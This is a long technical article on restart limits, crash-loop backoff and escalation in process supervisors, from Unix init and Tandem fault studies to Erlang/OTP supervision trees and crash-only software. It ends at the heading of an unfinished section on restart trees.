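# Restart limits, crash-loop backoff and escalation in process supervisors

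## Why restarting cures some failures and why it needs a limit

A process supervisor is a program that starts other programs, detects when they end and determines whether to restart them. Each running copy of a program is a process with its own memory. A process crashes when it ends because something went wrong, rather than because it finished its work or received a command to stop. On Unix machines the oldest supervisor is init, the first process the system starts. Later supervisors do the same job for systems ranging from a single telephone exchange to the clusters that run web services and AI agents.

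Restarting appeals to engineers because it doesn't require them to diagnose the failure. The supervisor starts a new copy of the dead process from a clean state, and quite often the copy works, but only if the cause of the failure has gone away. If a configuration file contains a typo, the new process reads the same file and dies in the same way. A supervisor that always restarts the process then produces a crash loop, an endless cycle of failures and restarts, sometimes many per second, that uses up processor time and fills the logs.

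Supervisors therefore restrict restarts. A restart limit caps the number of restarts within a period called the window. This cap is the restart intensity in Erlang and the start limit in systemd. A backoff is a delay before the next restart that grows with each failure. Kubernetes shows the status CrashLoopBackOff for a container waiting out this delay. Both need a reset rule, the condition under which the supervisor stops counting earlier failures. Without one, a server that crashed once a month would use up an allowance of ten restarts within a year. When restarts have not helped, the supervisor can escalate by passing the failure to a higher level that restarts more of the system or calls a person. It can also give up and leave the process down until something outside the supervisor intervenes.

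### Transient and deterministic faults

The classic argument for restarting comes from Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, began with how long a restart took on an ordinary large system. The operator took about three minutes to decide to restart and finished saving the machine's state by minute 8. The operating system was back at minute 12 and the database at minute 17, but the terminal network took until minute 70, and users were not settled back into their work until minute 90. One such outage every two weeks still leaves the system available 99.6 percent of the time, which Gray thought was no use to a hospital or a steel mill. Availability is the mean time between failures divided by the sum of the mean time between failures and the mean time to repair. A designer can therefore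 gain as much from making repair very fast as from making failure rare, and restarting one small module is much faster than restarting everything.

Gray studied what stopped Tandem's machines, using failures reported to the company over seven months from more than 2,000 systems. There were 166, or about one per system every 7.8 years. Customer interviews suggested that roughly half of all failures went unreported, so the true interval was probably nearer four years. About a third of the reports concerned new products with a recurring problem. Gray excluded these, along with failures of unduplicated disks, and analysed the remaining 107. Administration (people maintaining, operating and configuring the machines) accounted for 42 percent of them, software for 25 percent, hardware for 18 percent and the environment, mostly power cuts, for 14 percent. The cause of another 3 percent was unknown,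 and rounding takes the total slightly over 100. Software's share soon grew. Gray (1990), in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, attributed 62 percent of reported outages to software and 15 percent to operations.

In the 1985 figures, software stopped a given Tandem system only about once in 50 years, even though Tandem supplied about four million lines of code and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing, which makes several thousand bugs. Gray attributed this partly to Tandem building its software from fail-fast modules. A fail-fast process checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and if it finds an error, it signals a failure and stops. It shares no memory with other processes and communicates with them only through messages, so the damage tends to stay inside it. This matters for restarting because a process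 that keeps running with bad data may write it somewhere a restart will not clear.

The other part was a conjecture about which bugs remain in mature software. Reviews, tests and months of use remove most faults that recur on every attempt, since those are easy to reproduce. The remaining faults need an unlucky coincidence, such as exhausted storage, a lost interrupt or two processes reaching the same data in the wrong order. Resetting the program and retrying the operation will probably work, because the coincidence is unlikely to recur. Programmers called these transient faults Heisenbugs, because they tend to vanish when someone looks for them, and called repeatable, or deterministic, faults Bohrbugs. The conjecture doesn't cover new changes, such as a configuration file that somebody edited this morning.

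Gray reported one experiment, on the Tandem spooler, which queues jobs for printing. The spooler consisted of fail-fast processes with partners. When a process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as deterministic. In the error logs of several dozen systems, 1 of 132 software faults was deterministic. Gray also cited a study of MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system, in which about 90 percent of software faults in system code had a recovery routine and the routines succeeded 76 percent of the time. Overall, the system recovered from about 68 percent of these faults.

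The spooler count is weak evidence for a general law. It covers one well-worn component from one vendor, and a successful takeover does not prove that the partner went through the same circumstances again. Lee and Iyer (1995) later examined whether backups did so in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, using four months of failure reports from 1991 on Tandem's GUARDIAN operating system. Of 169 software failures whose severity they could classify, 138 halted a single processor while the backup carried on, a success rate of 82 percent. But the backup had run the same task again without hitting the fault in only 40 of those 138 cases. In 28, the backup never had to repeat the task, for example because it was an operator's command that nobody resubmitted. In 22, the process that failed was itself a backup, so the failure would not have happened without the backup scheme. Leaving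 out both groups lowers the success rate to about 75 percent.

Lee and Iyer also found 17 cases in which the same fault brought down the primary and then the backup. Counting these against the 40 survivals gives a cure rate of about 70 percent when the second attempt is known to have faced the same task, far below 131 out of 132. Under-reporting probably makes the 70 percent figure too low, since Tandem's engineers believed that about 80 percent of software failures never reached the database and that most of these were harmless single halts. A retry therefore cures many production faults, but the proportion varies with the software, and assuming 99 percent would be risky. A third attempt might not help where the second failed. Lee and Iyer made this point about adding a third process to each pair, since a fault that brings down two processes may well bring down three.

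### How a limit separates the two kinds of fault

A supervisor cannot determine which kind of fault killed a process by inspecting the dead process. It can restart the process, record the result, and compare that record with the restart limit to infer the kind of fault.

Suppose a transient fault recurs after each restart with probability p, independently of the other restarts. The probability that it recurs after n restarts in a row is pⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 3, this is 0.008, or 0.8 percent. A deterministic fault recurs every time, however many restarts are allowed. A process that has failed after all three restarts is therefore much more likely to have a deterministic fault than it was at the start.

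The probability that a fault is deterministic after several failed restarts also depends on how common deterministic faults were to begin with. In Gray's spooler, 1 fault in 132 was deterministic. After three failed restarts, the odds of a deterministic fault against a transient one are 1 to 131 × 0.008, or about 1 to 1.05, which is close to even. A fourth failure raises the probability of a deterministic fault to about 83 percent. If instead 30 percent of faults are deterministic, roughly the share in Lee and Iyer's comparison of 40 and 17, three failures already raise it to 98 percent. Reaching the same restart limit therefore leaves more doubt in polished software, where deterministic faults are rarer, than in rough software.

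A fault that recurs after half of restarts will exhaust a limit of three restarts in one case out of eight, and a limit of ten in about one case out of a thousand. This is a reason to allow more attempts where they take little time and few resources. But each extra attempt also delays somebody finding out that the process is permanently broken.

### When quick retries all fail together

The arithmetic above assumes that restarts fail independently, but quick restarts often don't. Suppose a service needs a database that is down for 30 seconds. Each new copy of the service starts, fails to connect and dies. If that takes a tenth of a second, ten restarts fail within one second because of the same outage, and the supervisor gives up on a service that has nothing wrong with it.

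In *respawn delay*, Miller (2010) quoted and answered a message about this problem from a user of Upstart, a replacement for init on Ubuntu Linux. The user described a service that crashes because a resource is missing, then crashes again as soon as it is restarted. Upstart stops trying, and the service stays down even after the resource returns. The user wanted a delay of a few seconds between attempts. Miller pointed to the restart limit setting, which changes the number of restarts allowed and the time window in which they are counted. But in the database example, raising the number from 10 to 100 would gain only ten seconds.

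Backoff spreads the same few attempts over a much longer time. In its usual form the delay doubles with each failure until it reaches a maximum:

delay before restart k = min(first delay × 2^(k−1), cap)

With a first delay of one second and a cap of 60 seconds, the delays are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, then 60 from then on. If each copy dies immediately, the restarts happen 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds after the first crash. The fifth restart comes just after a 30-second database outage ends, so it succeeds. If the database had come back at 32 seconds instead, the service would have stayed down until the sixth restart at 63 seconds, about twice as long as the outage. For longer outages, the cap limits the extra wait to a minute.

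Backoff can also prevent a restart limit from ever triggering. The schedule above allows only six restarts in the first two minutes and two or three in any later two-minute window. A limit of ten restarts in two minutes would never be reached, so a supervisor with both rules would restart a process with a deterministic fault once a minute forever. To make the supervisor eventually stop, the window has to be long enough to account for the delays, or the limit has to count failures since the process last ran properly. The rule for resetting that count then has to define "properly", usually as staying up for some minimum time.

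### Unix init

The init program of the 1980s and 1990s had a restart limit and a pause but no growing delay. Administrators listed programs in /etc/inittab and used the word "respawn" to mark those that init should restart whenever they ended. The typical entry was getty, which puts a login prompt on a terminal. Restarting getty is routine, because the process becomes the user's session and ends when the user logs out. Init therefore treats only a rapid series of exits as a sign of trouble.

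Oracle's *init.c* (2010), a Solaris source file that still carries AT&T copyright lines from 1984 to 1989, shows the restart limit inherited from System V Unix. If an entry respawns more than ten times in two minutes, init produces an error message and ignores the entry for five minutes. A signal from an operator clears all the counts and start times at once. According to a comment in the code, this prevents old timing data from blocking a command after someone has corrected a typing error in it. Linux adopted the same numbers. The *Init Man Page* (1998) says the rule is meant to stop a typing error in inittab, or the removal of a program listed there, from using up the system's resources.

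One user recorded this cycle in a bug report on Launchpad, a bug tracker that Ubuntu uses. The user had told init to respawn "date", a command that prints the time and exits. Init on older Red Hat and Fedora systems ran it ten times at 13:22:58, ten times at 13:27:59 and ten times at 13:33:00, pausing about five minutes between bursts, which comes to about 2,900 runs a day. "date" had finished normally every time, but a rule based on speed cannot distinguish that from crashing. The user's complaint was that Upstart ran the same command ten times and then never again.

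AIX, IBM's version of Unix, used a gentler schedule. According to IBM's *Command Respawning Too Rapidly From init, wtmp Filling Up*, init treated more than five runs in 225 seconds as a sign that the entry contained an error. It printed a message on the console, recorded only the first occurrence in the error log, and stopped running the entry for 60 seconds. If the problem continued, init allowed five runs every 240 seconds until the entry stopped failing at that rate or a user sent a signal.

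IBM gives an example of a deterministic fault that restarting could not cure. An inittab line that started a graphics server ended in "&", which tells the shell to run a command in the background. The shell that init had started could then exit immediately, and init responded as though the service had died. Deleting the "&" fixed the problem. Each attempt also added two records to a login history file, one for the start and one for the end, and IBM warns that the growing file can fill the disk. Even at the reduced rate of five runs every 240 seconds, a broken entry makes 1,800 attempts a day and adds 3,600 records, so the file keeps growing.

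These rules don't catch slow crash loops. A limit of ten respawns in two minutes allows one every 12 seconds, so a program that crashes every 15 seconds stays within the limit and can restart 5,760 times a day without a warning. On AIX the threshold is about 45 seconds per run, so a program that runs for a minute before each crash goes undetected.

The worst trouble came when the failing entry was the login program. In *INIT* (April 1991), a thread in a Usenet group for Unix on PCs, Moore reported that init had declared getty to be respawning too rapidly on the console and two virtual terminals, and that the system then hung. Slootman advised entering single-user mode, a minimal state for repairs, and checking that getty, its settings file and the terminal devices were all present and undamaged. Faults in any of these would be deterministic causes, but nobody could check for them without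 first getting into the machine.

Others in the thread had seen the same failure. Sjogren (1991), in *INIT*, had lost every login prompt and had to boot from a floppy disk to reach single-user mode. A getty started by hand there worked, but the failure returned when Sjogren went back to normal operation. Replacing the kernel and reinstalling the core disks did not help, so Sjogren eventually reinstalled everything. Donaldson (1991), in *INIT*, spent six hours and rebooted about 20 times from the installation disk before finding the cause, a long comment in the file that set the time zone. Shortening the comment fixed the problem, and lengthening it again brought the problem back. Donaldson guessed that init read the file into a fixed space in memory and overwrote its own data. If so, the fault was in the supervisor, although the message on the screen named getty.

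The pause left the operator with no way to log in, though it did not cause these failures, and unlimited restarts would not have produced a working prompt on Donaldson's machine either. The operator also could not use the quick remedy, a signal that makes init clear its counts and try again, because sending it normally requires logging in. Many years later, Red Hat's *Unable to boot machine "respawning too fast"* described the same problem on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, with init disabling entries 1 to 6, by convention the six console logins, for five minutes each.

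When a fault is transient, a long pause before the next restart can keep a service down after the fault has cleared. *How can I control ttyS0 respawning speed?* (Dor-Shifer, 2010) quotes a Gentoo Linux user whose serial login mostly worked but failed rapidly just after the machine started. The problem cleared up by itself, but the five-minute ban stayed in force, and the user had to wait it out after every restart of the server. A few seconds of backoff might have been enough.

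By 2010 Oracle's init treated its most important child process, the service manager, differently. This separate program had taken over starting most other services. If it failed three times, with an average of less than five seconds between failures, init opened a repair login called sulogin on the console. This escalates the problem to a person and gives them a way in to repair the system, but it works only if sulogin is intact. In *INIT* (1991), den Hartog reports encountering the same lockout on Esix, another Unix for PCs, then starting from the installation floppy, comparing files and finding that sulogin was damaged.

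## Erlang/OTP supervision trees, from the 1990s

Init supervised everything from a single level, so when it stopped restarting a login program, only a person at the console could take over. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telephone equipment, wanted its switches to handle many more failures without human help. A switch serves tens of thousands of people at once, and Däcker (2000), who managed Ericsson's computer science laboratory, listed ten requirements for its software, including continuous operation for many years, maintenance without stopping the system, and tolerance of both hardware failures and software errors. Armstrong (2003), in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, notes that a telephone exchange typically has less than two hours of downtime in 40 years, an availability of about 99.9994 percent.

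Switching software runs to millions of lines, and Armstrong's thesis assumes that such programs still contain errors when they go into service, even after testing. Armstrong began work in 1986 on the language that became Erlang. In 1996 Ericsson started OTP, the Open Telecom Platform, a set of libraries for building systems in Erlang. Its supervisor module lets programmers arrange supervisors in a supervision tree, in which each supervisor watches worker processes, other supervisors, or both.

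### Letting a process fail

Armstrong argues that a failed computer cannot repair itself, so a second computer has to detect the failure and handle it. Erlang applies the same idea to processes. The Erlang runtime, the program that executes Erlang code, creates these processes itself. They are much lighter than Unix processes, and one machine can hold hundreds of thousands. Like Tandem's fail-fast processes, they share no memory. A programmer can link two processes so that when one dies, the other receives a message identifying the dead process and giving the reason it died. The message has the same form when a whole machine dies, so the same recovery code covers both cases.

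Supervision changes how programmers write ordinary code. Armstrong gives the example of a program that translates instructions for a microprocessor. The specification maps "load" to 1 and "store" to 2, but doesn't define "jump". Armstrong advises leaving out a branch for undefined inputs, because there is nothing sensible to put in it. If the input is "jump", the process crashes, the error log records the input that caused the crash, and another process handles the recovery. Erlang programmers call this "let it crash". But if a file may be missing and the programmer knows what to do in that case, Armstrong doesn't count its absence as an error and expects the code to handle it.

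Separating recovery from the work itself keeps recovery code out of the working code and makes it reusable, since restarting a worker takes the same steps whatever the worker does.

But a restart can also discard good data, as a demonstration in the thesis shows. Armstrong ran a supervisor with three workers and a limit of five restarts in 1,000 seconds. One worker stored values under names. Armstrong stored the value 1 under the name "a", read it back, and sent a request that triggered a deliberate bug. The worker died and the supervisor restarted it. The next request for "a" returned an error, because the restart had erased the stored value along with the bad state.

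### The AXD301 switch

The main evidence in the thesis comes from the AXD301, a switch for voice and data networks that Ericsson first delivered in 1998. Armstrong analysed its software as of December 2001, when it had about 1.14 million lines of Erlang. The software used only 20 supervisors, and most of its supervision trees were flat.

The trees were flat because their builders had found that escalation rarely helped. Ulf Wiger, the chief software architect, found that restarting a failed process with the same arguments often worked, but when it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't work either. Armstrong summarizes this as "Cascading restarts do not work." This is one architect's experience, reported without counts, but it fits Lee and Iyer's doubt about whether a third process would survive a fault that had already brought down two. It also bears on the larger plan in Armstrong's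 thesis, that a system that cannot perform a task should fall back on a simpler one. Armstrong says the AXD301 did this only partially and by accident.

Simple restarts probably worked as well as they did partly because the switch kept its important data elsewhere. Setting up a call took six processes and a few milliseconds. If the system failed during that time, the call was lost and the client tried again. Once the call was connected, the switch saved what it needed in a record of about one kilobyte, copied it to a backup machine and destroyed the six processes. A later crash therefore destroyed little, unlike the crash in the demonstration.

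Armstrong offers two trouble reports as evidence of recovery. In one, from May 2003, a process that collected performance measurements crashed because a function had no branch for the values it received. Armstrong describes this as a hardware error that the system corrected. But in the report, Ericsson blames a combination of two software features, and the crashes stopped when somebody turned the measurements off. The fault looks deterministic, and it seems to have done little harm because it stayed inside one process. The other report comes from a test in April 2002, in which one processor took over work from another. The software logged several errors while calls continued normally. Neither extract shows a supervisor curing a fault with a restart, but both are good evidence for isolation. The first also shows the value of the error log, since Armstrong could find the faulty function without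 knowing what it was for.

The AXD301 is best known for a reliability figure of 99.9999999 percent, which would allow about 0.03 seconds of downtime a year. Armstrong's only source was a slide presentation about one customer's 11-node system, and nobody had documented how Ericsson arrived at it. Staff told Armstrong that recovery and live upgrades worked as expected, but the logs contained no record of either. Armstrong found no sign that they had failed, and reasoned that failures would have produced many trouble reports. The switch also had duplicated hardware, so even a carefully measured figure would not separate the supervisors' contribution from the hardware's. The case does show that a company could build and sell a very large system this way, and that its engineers trusted it.

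### Child types and restart strategies

A supervisor works from a list of its children, each of which is a worker or another supervisor. The manual for release 25, Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, defines three types of child:

- **Permanent:** the supervisor restarts the child whenever it ends, even if it finished its work.
- **Transient:** the supervisor restarts the child only if it ended abnormally. The name has nothing to do with transient faults.
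- **Temporary:** the supervisor never restarts the child.

The transient restart type would have helped the Launchpad user whose init kept rerunning "date", because a supervisor that checks why a process ended can avoid restarting a program that finished normally.

The supervisor also has a strategy, which determines what happens to the other children when one dies. Suppose a supervisor starts a database connection, then a cache that reads from the database, then a web server that reads from the cache. If the cache dies under one_for_one, the supervisor restarts only the cache. Under one_for_all, it stops the other two, then restarts all three. Under rest_for_one, it stops the web server, then restarts the cache and the web server, leaving the database connection alone. The supervisor starts children in the order they are listed and stops them in reverse, so rest_for_one suits a list in which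 each child depends on the ones before it.

The choice depends on whether the surviving children can work with a fresh copy of the dead one. A web server with open requests to the old cache might wait forever for answers. Restarting both avoids this, but an unnecessary restart interrupts healthy work.

### From a decaying counter to restart intensity

An Erlang supervisor terminates all its children and then itself if more than MaxR restarts occur in the last MaxT seconds, where MaxR and MaxT are configurable. The supervisor above it then applies its own restart strategy and limit to the terminated supervisor. Documentation for Elixir, which runs on the Erlang runtime, describes an error as persistent once restarts reach the threshold, as quoted in the forum thread *Which conditions lead to complete crash of a Supervision tree?*.

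A supervisor applies a single restart limit to all its children combined. If the limit is one restart in five seconds, two unrelated workers that each crash once in the same five seconds will bring down the supervisor and every other process under it.

The wording of the rule has hardly changed since the 1990s, but the calculation has. An early manual, Erlang/OTP's *Supervision Principles*, whose sample code carries a copyright line ending in 1997, called the rule the "restart frequency limit" and implemented it with a counter that decayed over time:

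new count = 1 + old count × (1 − seconds since the last restart / MaxT)

If the gap was too long, the count went back to 1. The supervisor died when the count went above MaxR. The printed formula compares the gap with MaxR, almost certainly a mistake for MaxT.

By 2021 the supervisor kept restart times in a plain list. Scott (2021), in *Optimize restart intensity calculation*, shows the code before and after a change that sped up the calculation without altering its results. At each crash, the supervisor discards times more than MaxT seconds old, adds the current time and counts the entries. If the count is no greater than MaxR, it restarts the child; otherwise it terminates. With MaxR set to ten, the supervisor therefore allows ten restarts within the window and terminates at the eleventh crash.

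The two methods stop a fast crash loop at the same point, but the decaying counter takes longer to stop a slow one. With a limit of ten restarts in 60 seconds, a child that dies every second exceeds the limit on its eleventh crash under either method. If it dies every five seconds, the list still exceeds the limit on the eleventh crash, 50 seconds after the first. The decaying counter doesn't pass 10 until the 21st crash, after 100 seconds, because it climbs more and more slowly towards 12.

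Armstrong's demonstration gave the limit as two bare numbers, 5 and 1000, but by release 18 the Erlang/OTP manual used two named settings, intensity and period. In current systems these default to one restart in five seconds. *Improve supervisor restart calculation* (Scott, 2024), a later change to the same code, kept those defaults. According to the release 25 manual, the defaults are safe for most systems, even with many levels of supervision, but programmers will probably want to adjust them.

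### Bursts and sustained rates

The manual's advice on adjusting the limit describes two quantities that MaxR and MaxT control. The burst size, the number of restarts allowed in quick succession, equals MaxR. The sustained rate, the number allowed per second over a long time, is roughly MaxR divided by MaxT.

| Limit | Largest burst | Sustained rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 restart in 6 seconds | 1 | one every 6 seconds |
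| 5 restarts in 30 seconds | 5 | one every 6 seconds |
| 10 restarts in 60 seconds | 10 | one every 6 seconds |
| 10 restarts in 1 second | 10 | ten every second |
| 5 restarts in 1 hour | 5 | one every 12 minutes |

The first three limits allow the same sustained restart rate, but a limit of 1 in 6 seconds allows only one quick restart after a transient fault.

Despite its short window, a limit of ten restarts in one second nominally lets a child crash ten times a second forever, which would add 864,000 crash reports a day to the log. In the 2021 source code, the actual maximum is about half that, because the supervisor records times in whole seconds and still counts restarts from the previous second. A limit of five restarts in 30 seconds allows at most 14,400 a day. The manual recommends this setting because the log fills slowly enough for somebody to notice the failures and fix them.

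If the window is too long, the supervisor can count unrelated crashes together. With a limit of five restarts in an hour, a child can crash five times in quick succession and recover, but if it crashes once more 50 minutes later, the supervisor gives up. The manual suggests a window of five or ten minutes for a burst of five. It also suggests that an embedded device with no operator might allow one restart a minute before escalating, while a system that must keep trying might allow one or two a second.

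### How limits multiply across levels

When a supervisor shuts down and its parent restarts it, the new supervisor starts with an empty list of restart times, so its children get their full allowance again. The manual therefore warns that limits at different levels multiply. If the top level allows ten restarts and the level below also allows ten, a crashing child restarts 100 times before the top supervisor shuts down. The manual describes this as excessive and suggests a top limit of three.

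The figure of 100 leaves out the crashes that trip each limit. In the source code, the lower supervisor ends on the child's eleventh crash. The top supervisor restarts it ten times and ends when it dies for the eleventh time. The child has then crashed 11 × 11 = 121 times. With a top limit of three, the lower supervisor dies four times, which makes 4 × 11 = 44 crashes. In general:

crashes before the top supervisor gives up = (MaxR at level 1 + 1) × (MaxR at level 2 + 1) × ...

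With three levels of supervisors, each with a restart limit of ten, the top supervisor gives up at the 1,331st crash. With the default limit of one, each level doubles the total, so five levels give 32. This is why the manual can describe the default as safe for deep trees.

These totals assume that the child starts properly and crashes afterwards. A child that fails to start can cause fewer failures, because a supervisor that is still starting stops at once when one of its children fails to start, without using its restart allowance. Klarna's *brod_supervisor3.erl*, a modified copy of the OTP supervisor, contains this code, and a comment in *supervisor_deadlock.erl*, one of OTP's own tests, describes the same behaviour. Suppose a worker crashes and can never start again because somebody deleted a file it needs. The lower supervisor uses up its ten restarts, and then each attempt to restart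 that supervisor fails as soon as the worker fails to start. If each failed attempt counts as a restart, two levels with limits of ten produce 11 + 10 = 21 failures instead of 121.

Escalation also stops more processes each time it moves up a level, because a supervisor that shuts down stops its healthy children too. Some of these may be processes that the program added while running, such as one for each connected user. When the parent restarts the supervisor, only the children on the original list are started again, so the users' processes are not restored.

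### Failures that never reach the next level

The multiplication rule applies only when every level reaches its restart limit. Often an upper supervisor never reaches its limit, because the supervisor below it terminates too few times within the upper one's time window.

If a child dies one second after each start and its supervisor allows ten restarts in 60 seconds, the supervisor terminates on the eleventh crash, 11 seconds after it started. Its parent, which has the default limit of one restart in five seconds, restarts it, and the supervisor dies again at second 22. The source code shows that the parent then keeps only times from second 17 onwards, so it discards the death at second 11, counts one restart and carries on. The child can crash 86,400 times a day and its supervisor about 7,850 times without the failure moving above the parent.

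Different limits for the parent give very different results with the same child:

| Parent's limit | When the parent gives up |
|---|---|
| 1 restart in 5 seconds | never |
| 10 restarts in 60 seconds | never |
| 3 restarts in 60 seconds | after 44 crashes, in 44 seconds |
| 1 restart in 60 seconds | after 22 crashes, in 22 seconds |

Giving the parent the same limit as the lower supervisor does not work. If both allow ten restarts in 60 seconds and the lower supervisor dies every 11 seconds, the parent restarts it at most six times in any 60 seconds and never exceeds its own limit. The parent gives up after 121 crashes only if the child crashes at least about twice a second. The manual warns that using the same limit at every level allows too many restarts, and if the child crashes somewhat more slowly than that, the number of restarts is unlimited.

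A programmer can calculate how long the parent's window must be for a crash loop to make the parent give up. If the child dies every d seconds and the lower limit is R₁, the lower supervisor dies every (R₁ + 1) × d seconds. A parent with limit R₂ gives up only if its window is at least R₂ × (R₁ + 1) × d seconds. With a limit of ten restarts in 60 seconds, the slowest crash loop that the lower supervisor can detect has a crash every six seconds. For this loop to make a parent with a limit of three give up as well, the parent's window must be at least 3 × 11 × 6 = 198 seconds. The default of five seconds is far too short. However, a longer window makes the parent more likely to count unrelated incidents together.

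OTP's developers have deliberately relied on a restart limit not triggering. One of their tests needs a restart loop, and according to a comment in *supervisor_deadlock.erl*, a limit of eight restarts in ten seconds should be high enough that the repeatedly failing child stays below it.

Escalation can also stop because of the child type. A supervisor that reaches its restart limit exits with the reason "shutdown", which Erlang treats as a normal exit. If its parent lists it as a transient child, the parent neither restarts it nor counts the exit against its own limit, so the whole branch stays down. The release 25 manual uses this combination in its example of a supervisor that supervises another supervisor. A programmer may want this behavior for an optional part of the system, but it will surprise anyone who expects "transient" to mean "restart after a failure".

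### Restarts without a delay

The standard supervisor limits restarts but has no backoff between them, so it handles short outages badly. With three levels of supervisors at the default limit, the 30-second database outage described earlier would end the top supervisor after eight crashes, in less than a second. A user in the forum thread *Supervisors > workers max_restarts* reported this problem with a worker that connected to an outside service. When the service was unavailable, the worker failed and brought down the whole application.

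RabbitMQ, an Erlang program that passes messages between other programs, had a similar failure in 2010. A plugin that displayed its status crashed when the clocks changed for daylight saving time and took RabbitMQ down. One developer proposed a modified supervisor with a growing delay. Radestock (2010), in *supervisor2*, pointed to an existing version with a fixed delay and thought that would be good enough. The bug was in OTP, and Radestock expected a fix before the next clock change.

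RabbitMQ's modified supervisor keeps the ordinary restart limit but changes what happens when a child exceeds it. According to the notes at the top of Klarna's copy, a programmer can mark a child as permanent with a delay in seconds. The supervisor restarts the child immediately until the child exceeds the limit, then stays alive, waits for the delay and tries again with the count reset. With a limit of five restarts in ten seconds and a delay of 30 seconds, a worker that always dies at once gets five quick restarts and a 30-second pause, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Init's five-minute pause worked in much the same way.

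Sackman (2011), in *regarding supervisor2*, replied to a user who called the delayed restart "seriously a life saver" but had noticed that the supervisor still listed the dead process during the wait. Staheev (2012), in *Issue with delayed restart of children in supervisor2*, found a more serious flaw. If many children exceed the limit together, they all wait the same delay and restart at the same time. The supervisor counts these as new restarts, so a group larger than MaxR exceeds the limit again, even if every child would now run properly. Klarna's copy of supervisor2 does not count delayed restart attempts.

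Other programmers built delays around the standard supervisor. *DelayedSup and DelayedServer*, a library for Elixir, puts an extra process between the supervisor and each child. When the child dies, the extra process waits before exiting too, and the wait doubles each time. This delays the restart because the supervisor doesn't detect the failure until the extra process exits.

Erlang programmers have long argued about whether the standard supervisor should delay restarts. Hebert (2015) argued in *Why have a supervisor behaviour?* that it should not, because a supervisor should return the system to a known, stable state, and a programmer who needs a delay is letting processes crash for the wrong reason. A supervisor cannot guarantee that a database on another machine is running, so a worker that uses one should start successfully in a disconnected state and try to connect by itself, with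 its own backoff. Callers then quickly learn that the database is unavailable, whereas during a delayed restart they would find no process at all.

Martyanoff (2021), in *delayed child restart with incremental back-off*, replied that this only deals with startup, while a process can crash at any time. Immediate restarts then produce a tight loop and repeated crash reports, and then the entire program stops, which is the opposite of what Martyanoff expected from a server. According to another message in the same thread, an option in the supervisor would save programmers from writing backoff into every worker. One opponent of the change admitted to implementing such delays "over and over" in worker code, and suggested making that easier.

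Scott (2021), in the same thread, observed that RabbitMQ's delay begins only after a child exceeds the restart limit, while Martyanoff wanted a delay before every restart. Delaying every restart would help a worker through a 30-second outage without exceeding its supervisor's limit but, like any backoff, could keep a permanently broken worker below the limit forever. RabbitMQ's version still allows quick recovery from transient faults, but a child with a delay never causes escalation.

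Hebert's approach seems better for outages that a programmer can foresee, because a running worker can report the problem to its callers. It does not help with unanticipated bugs, since the worker has no code to handle them. When an optional part such as RabbitMQ's status plugin fails, retrying after a delay is better than shutting down the message service. But if the rest of the system cannot work without the failed part, retrying forever would hide the failure from the supervisors above it, and someone would need an alarm to find it.

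OTP came close to adopting a restart delay. Carlsson (2021), also in that thread, had submitted a patch for one nine years earlier. The OTP team eventually agreed with the idea, but the patch needed more work, which Carlsson never found time to do. Hoguin (2021) said in the thread that a built-in delay would let RabbitMQ drop its own supervisor. A month later, Scott and Uhlig (2021) drafted a formal proposal in *EEP proposal*. They wrote that requests for delays had come up "time and again" and had probably led people to make modified copies of the supervisor. The release 25 manual, which describes every setting for a child, still lists no delay.

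### When the top supervisor gives up

Erlang groups supervision trees into applications, each with one top supervisor. When that supervisor exceeds its restart limit, it terminates along with its application. If the application is marked as permanent, the runtime then terminates all the other applications and itself, so a fault in one worker can stop everything on the node.

For a permanent application, this is the last step Erlang can take. Nothing inside the runtime survives to try again, so restarting it is up to whatever started it, which may be a person, a Unix service manager or Kubernetes. The opponent of built-in delays mentioned above saw no need for endless retries inside the tree because something outside can restart the whole program any number of times. Each new copy of the runtime begins with empty restart lists, so a worker with a deterministic fault can use up the restart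 allowance at every level again.

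## Experiments with escalating restarts and a reboot loop on Mars, 2001 to 2006

Ulf Wiger gave no counts for his finding that restarting the next level up rarely helped. At about the time Armstrong was studying Wiger's switch, George Candea and Armando Fox, computer scientists at Stanford University, began experimenting with escalating restarts. In *Recursive Restartability*, Candea and Fox (2001) described their aim as turning the reboot from a sledgehammer into a scalpel. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) reasoned that recovery can itself fail, so a system needs a plan for retrying it. Their plan was to restart the smallest suspected part first and, if the failure persisted, a larger part that contained it. A microreboot restarts a single component inside a running program.

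The work built on Gray's argument for fast repair, and Candea (2005), in *Crash-Only Software and Microreboot*, credits advice that Gray gave in 1999. An early trial used Mercury, the control software for a satellite ground station. A satellite typically passed overhead four times a day for about 15 minutes, so a slow restart could lose a whole session. The program that controlled the radio crashed often and restarted slowly, because it had to negotiate settings with the hardware each time. Candea's group split the program into a stable part that took over 21 seconds to restart and a crash-prone part that took less than six. Recovery became about four times faster, although nobody had fixed the bugs.

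### What makes a component safe to restart

A restart can destroy good data, as Armstrong's demonstration showed. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, responded by designing programs around crashes. Crash-only software stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering. Any large program will crash eventually, so its developers have to write recovery code anyway, and running that code at every start exposes its bugs sooner. A clean shutdown isn't necessarily quicker than a crash. In an informal comparison by Candea, Linux took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and start again but only 75 seconds to come back from a crash. Windows XP took 61 and 48 seconds, respectively, and neither system lost critical data.

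The off switch for a crash-only component is outside the component and runs none of its code, so it works even if the component is stuck or its data is damaged. On Unix the switch can be "kill -9", which makes the operating system end a process immediately without letting it clean up. Cutting the power to the machine has the same effect.

For the switch to be safe to use, a component must not hold the only copy of anything the user would have to enter again, such as the items selected during a shopping session. That data belongs in a separate store, such as a database, that can itself survive crashes. Other components must treat a restart as a normal event. If one of them calls a component that is restarting, it receives an estimate of how long to wait and then tries again. Repeating a request must not change the result, so that a retried bid is not placed twice. Each request also has an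 expiry time, so that retries eventually stop.

Candea requires a time limit on every wait. If a component doesn't respond in time, the caller reports it to the recovery manager, a separate program that orders restarts. The manager then crashes the component, even if it was only slow. Components hold locks and other shared resources on leases, which expire unless the holder renews them, so a failed component can't block the others forever.

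### The restart tree

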